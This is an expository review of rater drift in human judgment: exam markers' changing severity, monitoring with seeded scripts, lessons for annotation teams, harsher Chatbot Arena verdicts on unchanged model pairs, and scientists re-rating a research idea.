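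To capture drift, analysts let a marker's severity, c, change with time. Uto (2022) compares several ways to do this in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*. The simplest adds one term per day that all markers share, which shows whether the group has become harsher but not whether two markers have moved in opposite directions. A fuller version gives each marker a separate severity for each day. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, also let severity differ by task. Each refinement leaves fewer marks from which to estimate each severity. Uto therefore assumes that a marker's severity today is probably close to what it was yesterday, and estimates how much each marker's severity tends to change from one day to the next.

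Uto tried this on 134 essays by Japanese university students. Ten markers scored every essay on a five-point rubric. Each marker worked through the essays in a different random order, a quarter of them on each of four days. Five more markers followed instructions to mark badly, for example by growing harsher every day. The table gives the estimated severities of five of the fifteen markers, in standard deviations of student ability. Higher numbers mean harsher marking.

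| Marker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, no special instructions | −0.94 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| 4, no special instructions | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| 6, no special instructions | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 11, told to grow harsher | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 13, told to alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 |

The estimates matched the instructions, which is good evidence that the method works. Marker 6, who had not been told to drift, became more lenient by almost half a standard deviation in three days. Uto's formula includes a multiplier of 1.7, so an essay with an even chance of getting the higher of two adjacent marks from this marker on day 1 would have had a 69% chance on day 3. But eight of the ten ordinary markers never moved by more than 0.2. Markers differed from one another by much more than they drifted, and the harshest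 and most lenient were 1.4 apart on the first day.

The analysis can separate a change in the markers from a change in the essays only because the essays were read in random order, so that each one reached different markers on different days. If every marker had read the same quarter of the essays on day 4, low marks that day would have fit harsher markers and weaker essays equally well. Adding 1 to every marker's severity that day and 1 to the ability of those students would have left the formula's predictions unchanged, since (θ + 1) − (c + 1) = θ − c.

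### What happens in real exams

Congdon and McQueen's conference abstract, *The Stability of Rater Characteristics in Large Scale Assessment Programs* (1997), describes an eight-day study of markers' severity in a large school writing assessment in Australia. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013), a report for Ofqual, summarises the version that appeared in 2000, which covered the writing of 8,285 pupils. Nine markers became harsher over the period and one became more lenient.

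Other studies in the same summary had mixed results on whether markers become harsher or more lenient over time. Pinot de Moira and colleagues found in 2002 that 78 markers of an English writing test were slightly harsher on average at the end of several weeks than at the start. Lunz and Stahl found in 1990 that markers of essay and clinical exams were severe in an early half-day session and more lenient afterwards. In *Rater effects on essay scoring* (2011), Leckie and Baird found no common direction in national curriculum tests, but individual markers varied a great deal.

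Myford and Wolfe's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) used a check that an annotation team could copy. On the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, an American exam for secondary-school students, 101 markers also scored 28 check essays. According to Baird and colleagues, a small proportion of the markers drifted significantly, some up and some down. Unstable markers tended to deviate at a single check rather than as part of a trend. A supervisor who retrains everybody after one bad check will therefore often treat a problem that would have gone away without retraining.

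Baird and colleagues' own data came from the 2009, 2010 and 2011 AS-level papers in geography and psychology, which English students usually take at 17. They found no evidence that markers changed during a marking period. However, a marker's severity in one year was only moderately correlated with their severity in another for geography, and not significantly correlated for psychology. The researchers did not expect high correlations, because differences between markers were small. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and also reports that individual markers were unstable, which made predictions from one year to the next difficult but not impossible.

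The effect on students can still be slight. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a study of three consecutive rounds of an American testing programme. Marking was stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher for short English answers. For essays, it became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Drifts in opposite directions partly cancel in a total score, but they would not if something made all the markers harsher or all of them more lenient.

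### Harsher, narrower or less accurate

A marker who grows harsher or more lenient has moved c. This is the plainest counterpart of recalibration in feedback data.

A marker can also start giving more scores near the middle of the scale, which exam researchers call centrality. Jin and Eckes (2022) describe its sign as scores that vary less than expected given how much the work varies. In the first section's terms this is a compressed scale, so it can also be recalibration. Caution would produce the same pattern, since a marker who knows that someone checks the marks can avoid large errors by giving a lot of 3s. The change may not show up in average severity at all. Uto told one marker to use mainly scores of 2, 3 and 4 and another to use mainly 1, 3 and 5, and both had nearly constant severity throughout. The difference in how they used the scale showed up only in the estimated steps between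 scores.

When a marker becomes less accurate, their marks follow the quality of the work less closely. The ordinary many-facet model cannot represent this. It assumes that all the judges are competent, as *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (Wang, 2025) points out. Newer versions multiply the right-hand side of the model's equation by a discrimination term, which is large for a marker who sharply separates good work from bad. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets that term rise and fall smoothly along the sequence of ratings, to allow for learning, fatigue or recalibration. It also lets a score depend on the quality of whatever the rater judged just before. The paper applies the model to ratings of smell, where the researchers had recorded the order of the samples.

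Falling accuracy looks more like fatigue than a changed standard, but reprioritization can also cause it. A marker who begins to care more about spelling than argument will mark some scripts above the chief examiner's mark and others below it, and so will look careless. Re-marking the same scripts should help distinguish reprioritization from carelessness, because marks based on new priorities should come out much the same the second time.

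Accuracy is also the hardest of these to monitor. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested statistical checks on simulated markers in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*. The checks were useful for detecting changes in severity and in the use of the middle of the scale, at least when the changes were moderate or large. Practice and fatigue effects, which alter accuracy, had to be very large before the checks were more likely than not to catch the marker.

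### Seeded scripts, retraining and feedback

The big English boards scan students' papers and split them into clips, each containing the answer to one question or part of one. Before marking begins, the chief examiner marks a set of clips. The software then mixes, or "seeds", these into each marker's queue, where markers cannot tell them from the rest. In a separate check called backreading, a team leader re-marks some of a marker's ordinary clips with the original mark in view.

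Seeding is a better test than backreading because it is blind. Baird and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Baird, Leckie and Meadows, in which supervisors' marks were significantly closer to the original marks when the supervisors could see them. Agreement in backreading therefore partly reflects supervisors' reluctance to overrule markers. But in the geography and psychology papers, the seeds were few, uneven in number and not a random sample, and Baird and colleagues warn against generalising from them. Such a set can catch a marker who has gone badly wrong, but it gives a poor estimate of how reliable the marking is overall.

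When a marker scores seeds incorrectly, the board can retrain the marker, have someone else rescore the work or dismiss the marker, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. There is more evidence on the format of training than on whether training stops drift. In *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*, Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers compared three ways of training markers, who then scored 400 student essays. Online training was considerably faster, and the researchers found no clear difference in the quality of the marks.

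Training can itself create differences in severity. Baird, Leckie and Meadows found that markers who trained together were similarly severe, even though the correct marks were set centrally rather than by the person who trained them. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* recommends giving markers personal feedback by phone after the board approves them to start marking. It also recommends checking that they give the right marks and do so on the intended basis. This would catch a marker who has reconceptualized the question but still happens to give the expected mark.

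Hoskens and Wilson came closest to directly testing whether markers overcorrect when told about their drift. Markers in California's Golden State Examination scored essays over five successive periods. The researchers gave severity estimates to the table leaders, who interpreted them and reported to the markers. The markers drifted towards the mean, so the harsh and the lenient became more alike. Successful feedback would have this effect, but so would chance, because some of the most extreme estimates in any period are extreme by luck. The study had a control condition to separate the two explanations, but Hoskens and Wilson report that the comparison failed, probably through contamination. If harsh markers had overcorrected, they would have overshot the average and become lenient. Movement towards the mean gives no sign of that, but a group average could conceal a few markers who did overshoot,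 so it is still unclear whether feedback causes overcorrection.

### Double marking, adjusted marks and comparisons

If two people mark each script independently, some of their errors cancel. In Uto's simulations, where many markers drifted, adding a third marker per essay reduced the typical error in a student's estimated ability from 0.55 to 0.47 standard deviations. With two markers, using the better drift model instead of treating each day as unrelated to the last reduced the error by less, from 0.57 to 0.55.

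Double marking has given less encouraging results in real exams. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that Ofqual found a small benefit from double marking and called the case for it "not compelling". For one 16-mark business studies question, a second marker lowered the chance of a correct grade by about two percentage points. Double marking is also expensive, and it does not correct drift that both markers share. Asking more questions may be a better use of the same money. In a study of 40 history markers that Baird and colleagues describe, increasing the number of essay questions from three to six, with one marker for each script, would be expected to raise reliability from 0.86 to 0.91.

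Statistical adjustment takes less work, since the board only has to estimate each marker's severity and correct the marks for it, but the estimate can go out of date. Uto's marker 11 was the most lenient of all on day 1 but harsher than average on day 4. An adjustment fixed on day 1 would still be lowering this marker's scores on day 4, so students would lose marks to both the harsh marking and the adjustment. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, raised the same worry about the clinical skills exam for American doctors. The weak correlations between years in the psychology papers suggest that last year's adjustments are a poor guide to this year's marking. Engelhard, in *Differential Rater Functioning*, also advises caution about routine adjustment and recommends looking closely at each suspect marker's unexpected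 marks.

Boards can compare years more directly by having this year's markers rescore last year's scripts. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* did this for a statewide reading and writing test, and the resulting adjustment changed some students' proficiency classifications. However, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the choice of scripts can by itself make markers look stricter, more lenient or stable, because the original marks are partly due to luck. Suppose a developer has many borderline answers, each with a 69% chance of acceptance on any reading, and chooses as anchor items only those that annotators accepted in January. In December the same annotators, applying the same standard, will accept 69% of them. Acceptance will appear to have fallen by 31 points even though the standard hasn't changed. Choosing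 anchors at random from all the January answers, including the rejected ones, avoids this.

Pairwise comparison cancels out a marker's severity but not a change in the marker's priorities, as in the first section's rating model. It also leaves the board without a standard, because a ranking of this year's scripts cannot show whether the best would have passed last year unless the pool includes some of last year's. As a compromise, markers can judge each text against fixed examples, or benchmarks. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* tested this on primary-school pupils' writing. The scores agreed with those from ordinary marking methods and depended less on who did the marking.

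### Automated scorers that learn from the marks

Exam boards have their own version of the reward model, a program that learns from human marks to score essays. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that such systems outperformed human markers on every measure in French language certification. It also shows that such results depend heavily on who supplies the reference marks. Each marker typically supplied half of the final score in the study's main set of essays, but at most a tenth in another set with many more markers. Human markers did worse on that second set, while the automated scorers did slightly better. Some of the humans' success on the main set was probably due to their own marks being part of the score they were compared with. The study also casts doubt on the accuracy claimed for scorers that learned from essays with only one marker each, since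 a scorer can do well on such a test by copying that marker's habits.

Language models now mark essays too, and researchers are treating them as markers. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement to the evaluation of language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits the severity of language models that score essays, and their instability between versions. It also cites work by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish that uses item response theory to correct human labels in AI evaluation for rater effects. Fatigue doesn't affect a fixed model, but a new version can change how severely every script is marked at once. Rerunning the seeded scripts whenever the version changes would reveal this.

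### What an annotation team could borrow

Most of these methods would work unchanged for human feedback. A senior annotator can score a few hundred saved answers in advance, and the labelling software can mix them into everyone's queue throughout the project without identifying them as checks. Some ordinary answers should also go to a second annotator who can't see the first label. If the team records who gave each label and when, and allocates answers at random, it can use the formula above to estimate each annotator's severity in each week. Myford and Wolfe's results suggest waiting until an annotator fails a second check before acting.

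The parallel with exam marking fails because the material annotators judge changes over time. Students have finished writing before marking begins, so a board that hands out scripts at random can expect the same average quality in the first week and the last, and a fall in the average mark suggests that the markers have become more severe. Annotators see new answers from newer models every month, so even if answers are assigned at random within each month, a rise in ratings could mean either that the answers improved or that the annotators became more lenient. In this respect, a long annotation programme is more like many years of exams than one marking season, so the unstable results between years are the more relevant ones.

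Seeds also go out of date as better answers raise annotators' expectations. Suppose annotators accept half of a set of seeds in January, and their standard then rises by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Acceptance falls from 50% to 38%, which is easy to see. By the following year, the standard may have risen so far that annotators accept only 5% of the same set. Another rise of 0.5 would then lower acceptance to 3%, a change that a team with a hundred seeds could easily miss. The team therefore needs to keep adding newer answers, and to run old and new seeds side by side for a while to compare the two sets. The senior annotator who scores the new seeds has also been reading better answers, and should rescore some of the old seeds blind in the same sitting.

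## Harsher verdicts on unchanged models in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare language models for free. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes before learning the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for comparisons because it is difficult to hold so many different people to one grading rubric. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes. According to its *FAQ*, Arena still computes its rankings from votes on anonymous models, using the Bradley–Terry model.

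Visitors in 2023 and 2024 could vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The last option is an absolute judgment, so Arena collected absolute and comparative judgments on the same screen. If voters' standards rise, "both are bad" should become more common for the same two models. The choice between the two answers should change much less, because voters hold both to the same standard.

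Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to investigate why users so often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes it has, because a company can change the model behind a product's name. For example, ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 from how it had handled them that March. But users who have since tried better chatbots might also complain about one that hasn't changed.

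### Pairs of models that stayed the same

Chen and colleagues needed models that did not change. Of the 129 models in Arena's public voting log, 33 were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, that companies publish as unchanging. Another 73 were open-weight models whose developers had released a single finished version for anyone to download. The researchers excluded the other 23, whose names (gemini-pro, for instance) could refer to different models at different times. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 "frozen pairs", in which neither model changed.

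A frozen pair is a less stable reference than a saved answer, because each Arena visitor writes a new prompt and gets new answers. A change in the votes could therefore come from a change in the prompts. The log omits the text of prompts and answers but records each prompt's language and length, each answer's length, and tags for features such as complexity and creativity.

The overall share of "both are bad" votes would be a misleading measure of voters' standards, because Arena keeps adding and retiring models and changing how often each pair appears. Suppose that in January half the votes compare two weak models and half compare two strong ones, and that "both are bad" gets 40% of the votes on the weak pair and 10% on the strong pair. By June those rates have risen to 45% and 15%, but the strong pair now gets 80% of all votes. The overall share has fallen from 25% to 21%, although voters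 have become harsher on both pairs.

To avoid this, the researchers used a regression with pair fixed effects, which gives each pair its own baseline:

chance of "both are bad" = αₚ + β × months since May 2023.

Here αₚ is the baseline for pair p, and β is the monthly change shared by all pairs. Because the baseline accounts for how good the two models are, β depends only on how votes on the same pair change over time. In the example, β would be 1 percentage point a month.

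News stories and website faults can affect all of a week's votes at once, so the votes are not independent. The researchers therefore treated votes from the same week as related, along with votes on the same pair. The standard error of their main estimate was 0.07 when they accounted only for votes on the same pair, and rose to 0.18 when they also accounted for votes from the same week.

### Rejections rose while preferences held steady

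Voters became harsher. The table shows the results for frozen pairs, with changes in percentage points a month.

| Vote | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

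A decisive vote picks a winner. The last row covers only pairs whose ratings differ by at least 20 points on the Elo scale, which Arena borrowed from chess. A 400-point lead on this scale means ten-to-one odds of winning.

The direction of the change is clearer than its speed. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and most pairs were on the site for only a few months. Giving each pair equal weight in each month reduces the estimate to 1.45 points a month, and restricting the data to pairs with at least six months of votes reduces it to 1.10. In the month-by-month estimates, the share rose 17.8 points between May 2023 and August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. A rise of 1 to 2 points a month is a safer summary than the headline figure.

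Fourteen pairs of frozen models received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and the combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rise was about 1.5 percentage points a month. The pairs included gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, one of the strongest match-ups of 2023, and pairs of small open models.

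The site's overall figures don't show this change. Across all models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. But the models had improved in that time, and an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Voters rejected both answers about as often as before because they judged more harshly as the answers got better, just as the trainee's rating stayed at 5 because both skill and standard had risen.

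Over the 7.4 months of 2024 data, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by no more than 1.9 points in either direction, with 95% confidence, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stable share is persuasive evidence that voters had not become careless, since carelessness would have moved their choices towards 50–50. The share would also have fallen if the stronger model had deteriorated and its opponent had not.

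The result for 2023 is less clear. In the first months, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. It then partly recovered, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The early votes were few and covered a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. But the study can't show that comparisons were stable throughout.

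Even a steady share doesn't prove that every preference stayed the same. If voters came to value accuracy more, some of the stronger models would gain votes and others would lose them, and the average might not move. A higher threshold also changes which votes are decisive, because comparisons between two poor answers drop out first. If the stronger model did unusually well or badly in those comparisons, its share of the remaining votes would change even if voters' preferences didn't.

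### Harder prompts, altered models and a redesigned page

To test whether people rejected more answers because they asked harder questions, Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags. A language model applied the tags to every prompt using the same written criteria, so the meaning of "complex" did not depend on the year. With these controls, the rise was 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 for easy English prompts without follow-up questions, and at least 1.5 in each of the seven most common languages. For prompts that recur often, the estimate was 1.61, but there were too few votes to exclude zero.

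The tags cannot capture everything that makes a prompt difficult. For example, a voter who has learned that chatbots miscount letters or invent references may write a short, simple prompt that most models fail. The researchers used the economist Emily Oster's method to estimate how strongly unrecorded features would have to be linked to the date to explain the whole rise. They found that this link would have to be 36 times as strong as the link between the recorded features and the date.

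That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because it depends on the assumption that all the features of a prompt together could explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes on a given pair. If they could explain 10%, the required link would fall to 2.7 times as strong, and a link of equal strength would cut the rise to 0.98 points a month. If they could explain 23%, a link of equal strength would remove the rise entirely. Individual votes are noisy, so 23% may be too high. But the exact wording of a prompt often determines whether two models fail on it, and nobody can determine the true percentage without the text of the prompts.

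The models may also have changed in practice, since a company can run the same version with new standing instructions or a lower limit on answer length. The rise was 1.41 points a month for pairs of dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 2.12 for pairs of open-weight models. The researchers also checked whether the answers of 40 models changed in length, and only 8 models were stable. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month, while those from claude-3-opus shrank by 3.2%. New settings could have caused these changes, but so could new kinds of prompt. When both models had stable lengths, the rise was 1.16 points a month, about a third lower than the main estimate. Changes in how companies ran the models may therefore explain some of the drift, although the stable pairs also differ from the full set in their models and dates.

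Arena's developers changed the voting page's code 56 times during the period, and 11 of those changes were large. A more prominent "both are bad" button could raise that option's share of votes overnight. To exclude such jumps, the researchers estimated the trend only within the periods between changes. The share rose 2.61 points a month between large changes and 1.03 between changes of any size. Jumps at the large changes averaged 1.6 points up or down, the same as on dates when nothing much had happened. These tests rely on the dates when developers saved the code, which may differ from the dates when visitors first saw it.

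On 7 August 2024 the site's daily traffic jumped by about 30%, and the share of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs rose by 8.7 points almost at once. The cause is unknown, but different visitors or different prompts are more likely than a change in standards, which wouldn't happen that quickly across a large public. Leaving out that week reduces the main estimate only to 1.56 points a month. But the jump inflates the August figure in the month-by-month estimates, and it shows that something other than a slow change in standards can have a large effect on the share.

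### Returning voters and new arrivals

Enthusiasts may have visited Arena first and sceptics later. The average verdict could then become harsher without anyone changing their mind, as when stricter newcomers replace some of an annotation team. Studies of online shopping have often attributed falling product ratings to the fact that early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones do.

To test this, Chen and colleagues followed voters over time. They found 24,508 voter identifiers with votes at least a month apart, which made up 6% of identifiers but accounted for 29% of the votes on frozen pairs. When they compared each identifier with itself, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. They also ran a stricter test on the 11,642 votes in which the same identifier had judged the same pair more than a month apart. In those votes, the share rose by 2.30 points a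 month, with a standard error of 0.68.

New arrivals were harsher too. The researchers compared the first recorded votes of identifiers that appeared at different times but judged the same pair of models. With each later month of arrival, the first vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". These people couldn't have become harsher by voting on Arena, unless they had voted before under a different identifier. They may have used better chatbots elsewhere or been more critical to begin with.

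The evidence about returning voters is also limited because the identifiers come from network addresses, which don't always correspond to individuals. Everyone in a household or on a university network may share one address, and one person may use several. An address used by an enthusiast in 2023 might have passed to a sceptic by 2024. Comparing votes with the same identifier therefore reduces the effect of a changing mix of voters but may not remove it. The comparison also covers only people who came back, and someone who votes for months may grow more critical than a casual visitor.

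### What could have raised the standard

Chen and colleagues explain the drift with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to the theory, people judge things against a reference level that combines their past experiences. A year of using better and better chatbots raises someone's reference level, so an answer that once seemed good now seems mediocre. In 1971 Brickman and Campbell called the result a hedonic treadmill, in which improvements raise expectations and leave satisfaction about where it was.

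The theory predicts slow change, because one more experience barely moves a level built from hundreds. A different mechanism, momentary contrast, would make a voter harsher straight after seeing an excellent answer. Arena is a good place to test this because the site, not the visitor, chooses which models appear. Chen and colleagues found that voters were not harsher after a battle that included a stronger model. An extra 100 rating points for the better model in the previous battle changed the chance of a "both are bad" vote by −0.11 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers compared each identifier with itself, the change was −0.25 percentage points, so voters were if anything slightly milder.

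This makes momentary contrast unlikely, but it isn't strong evidence for adaptation, because the previous battle would also have no effect if harder prompts or a general loss of enthusiasm for AI had caused the drift. To show adaptation, researchers would need to know which chatbots each voter had used, and the log covers only Arena. The average rating of the models on the site tracks the harsher verdicts closely, but it rose in almost a straight line (its correlation with the date is 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit just as well.

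It is also unclear what changed in the voters. In the first section's rating model, a person votes "both are bad" when the larger of q(a) and q(b) is below the threshold c. Such votes become more common if c rises, which is recalibration, or if voters scrutinize answers more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers q. A voter who starts checking facts they used to take on trust may have reprioritized accuracy without expecting any more of a good answer. Closer scrutiny should also change which answer voters prefer in some comparisons, so the steady preferences of 2024 are slight evidence for a higher threshold. But preferences would also stay steady if voters found more flaws in both answers equally.

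Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish closer reading from a higher threshold for acceptable answers. If voters spot more of the flaws than they used to, they are reading more closely, and if they spot the same flaws but now find them unacceptable, their threshold has risen. They also propose an experiment in which some people work with stronger AI and others with weaker AI before everyone rates the same saved answers. Because the experimenters would decide who used which AI, a difference between the groups' ratings would show the effect of exposure.

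### Older synthetic speech beside newer systems

Speech synthesis researchers have found much larger effects from the other systems rated in the same test. Listeners usually rate one clip at a time from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate older systems from the Blizzard Challenge 2013, a speech synthesis contest, alongside four modern ones. The older systems' scores dropped by a full point.

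Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with 187 systems that listeners had rated together. They repeatedly removed the lower-rated half until 11 remained, and new listeners rated each smaller set. One system scored 1.28 points lower among the final 11 than it had among all 187. The cause is range-equalizing bias, people's tendency to use the whole scale no matter how good or bad the clips are.

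This effect should appear as soon as the comparison set changes and disappear when the old set returns, whereas a change in rater standards over months should show up even when the set stays the same. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated listening tests with identical clips within about a year and found no decline, with an average difference of 0.015 points. But on Arena, verdicts on the same pair of models became harsher. However, the test of momentary contrast covers only the previous battle, so everything else a voter had seen that week could still have acted as a comparison set.

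### Correcting a model's record with other models' votes

A platform can correct for the drift without knowing its cause if the drift affects all models alike. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rises from 12% in January to 20% in June. Over the same months, the share on frozen pairs that don't include this model rises by 7 points. Subtracting those 7 points leaves 1 point, the most the platform should attribute to the model itself.

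Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For 17 of them, "both are bad" votes rose significantly, so a company watching only its own model would probably have concluded that the model had got worse. The average rise was 1.40 points a month, but it fell to 0.19 when the researchers subtracted the monthly changes on other models' pairs. With that adjustment, three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

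The correction removes about 86% of the average trend, and the result isn't circular because the correction never uses the votes it corrects. It does not show that voters' standards caused the drift, though. If everyone had started writing harder prompts, all the models would have done worse together, and the subtraction would have worked equally well. The correction is weaker when a change affects models unequally, such as a rise in coding questions that some models handle badly. This may explain why some models still show a trend.

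The method requires a platform to keep serving some old models after better ones arrive. Arena did this without intending to create a reference set. Saved prompts with saved answers would be a stricter reference, and a study that had scientists rate an unchanged research idea twice comes closer to that design.

A platform may want to leave the drift in some of the figures it publishes. If people now use chatbots for more demanding work, their dissatisfaction with an old model is real, and a company deciding whether to replace that model needs to know about it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the corrected measure next to the raw one.

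### How harsher verdicts can leak into a ranking

Although voters' preferences were stable in 2024, rising standards can still affect rankings based on those preferences, depending on how the rankings count "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues' ratings treat each one as a tie, giving both models half a win. The Hugging Face discussion *Human level representation?* quotes rating code that does the same. As standards rise, decisive votes turn into half-wins for both models, so the stronger model's lead shrinks.

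The following arithmetic is this reference's own. If a model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, its expected score is

(decisive share × ⅔) + (remaining share × ½).

| | Decisive votes | Win share among them | Expected score | Implied lead on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 64% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 75 points |
| After the drift | 50% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 58 points |

At the rate measured in 2024, the share of decisive votes would fall from 64% to 50% in about seven months. The stronger model's lead would shrink by 17 points, even though voters who pick a winner would still prefer it just as often.

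The order of these two models does not change, but the drift could change the order of models that were added at different times. Suppose an older model played all its battles against one opponent before the drift, and an equally good newer model plays the same opponent afterwards. Both win two-thirds of the decisive votes, but the newer model's rating is 17 points lower. It would have to win 71% of those votes to match the older model's rating. Direct battles between the older and newer models would narrow the gap, so the error should be largest for models that rarely play each other.

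Other ways of counting votes can be more misleading. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, scores "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. With ties steady at 19%, the stronger model's average score under this rule would fall from about 52% to 43% over the same seven months. Anyone reading that score as a win rate would think the stronger model had become the weaker one.

Leaving out the votes without a winner would stop the leak. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found another reason to do so in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They used four rating systems to predict each result in three sets of Arena votes from the ratings so far. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made the predictions more accurate, by about 1% for the Bradley–Terry model and 3% for Elo. A draw was about 37% more likely when the prompt was very easy, but the closeness of the two models' ratings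 made little difference. Draws made up 30–40% of the votes, so they probably include "both are bad" verdicts as well as ties, which would mix prompts on which both models succeed with prompts on which both fail.

The leak seems to have made little difference to Arena's overall order during this period. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their ratings from decisive votes alone, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the originals. But the 129 models ranged from very weak to very strong, so even with a correlation that high, models with similar ratings could still have swapped places, which matters because companies often advertise leads of only a few points.

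Dropping the votes also discards information, since a person who rejects both answers may still think one is less bad. Chen and colleagues suggest asking every voter which answer is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. A higher standard would then change only the voter's judgments of acceptability, and the comparison would still count in full.

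## Scientists rating the same research idea twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, some weeks apart. The study used saved text instead of frozen models. They also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings to test whether its ideas would still look better in the second.

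Sixty-three researchers from six departments, ranging from mechanical engineering to sociology, completed both rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Each time they rated seven ideas in random order. A language model had generated six, and the seventh was a control that stayed the same in both rounds. The researchers didn't know they would see any idea again. They scored each idea on eight dimensions, including originality, clarity, effectiveness and ease of implementation, and gave it an overall quality score from 0 to 10.

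Zhang and colleagues took the control idea from a published paper by other authors, close to the participant's field, and had a language model summarise it in the same template as the AI ideas. The control was therefore human-written only in the sense that people had the idea. Postdocs, students and research staff received the same ideas as the faculty member they worked for, so their ratings are not fully independent, and the study's confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

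### How far one rating can be trusted

The control's average score rose by 0.44 points between rounds, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The interval includes zero, so the rise may be due to chance. If anything, the scientists became more lenient, whereas Arena's voters became harsher.

An earlier version of the paper reported stronger evidence of a rise, 0.61 points with a P value of 0.005. It covered 57 people and excluded three whose ratings of the control had changed by unusually large amounts. This screened people by the quantity the study set out to measure, although survey researchers do often screen out careless respondents. When Zhang and colleagues tried seven screening rules on the full group of 63, the rise varied from 0.31 to 0.48 points and was statistically significant under only one rule.

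The same data show how consistent individuals were. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, give the American drug regulator's definition of test–retest reliability, which is the stability of scores over time when nobody expects the thing measured to change. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, roughly

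variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between one person's ratings).

The intraclass correlation for the control idea was 0.586, so about 59% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between participants, or between the controls they received, and the other 41% came from ratings that changed on the second reading. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* classes values from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, following Koo and Li. This version of the statistic measures absolute agreement, so it falls if everybody scores a point higher the second time. Qin and colleagues recommend it for that reason over versions that measure only consistency, which would ignore such a shift.

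The standard error of measurement expresses the same inconsistency in points. It was 1.585, which is the typical error in a single rating. de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, explain how to turn it into the minimal detectable change, the smallest difference between two ratings that falls outside measurement error:

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 = 4.39 points.

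The formula includes √2 because both ratings contain error. If a scientist first gave an idea a 5, the second rating would have to be below 1 or above 9 for anyone to be confident that the change was more than ordinary inconsistency. Yet a drop of only two points might get a grant proposal rejected, even though a single pair of ratings could not establish that the reviewer's opinion had changed.

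Averages are more precise than individual scores because errors partly cancel. *Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire*, a study of injured runners, divides the individual figure by the square root of the number of people. For 63 scientists that gives 0.55 points, so the observed rise of 0.44 is slightly below that threshold.

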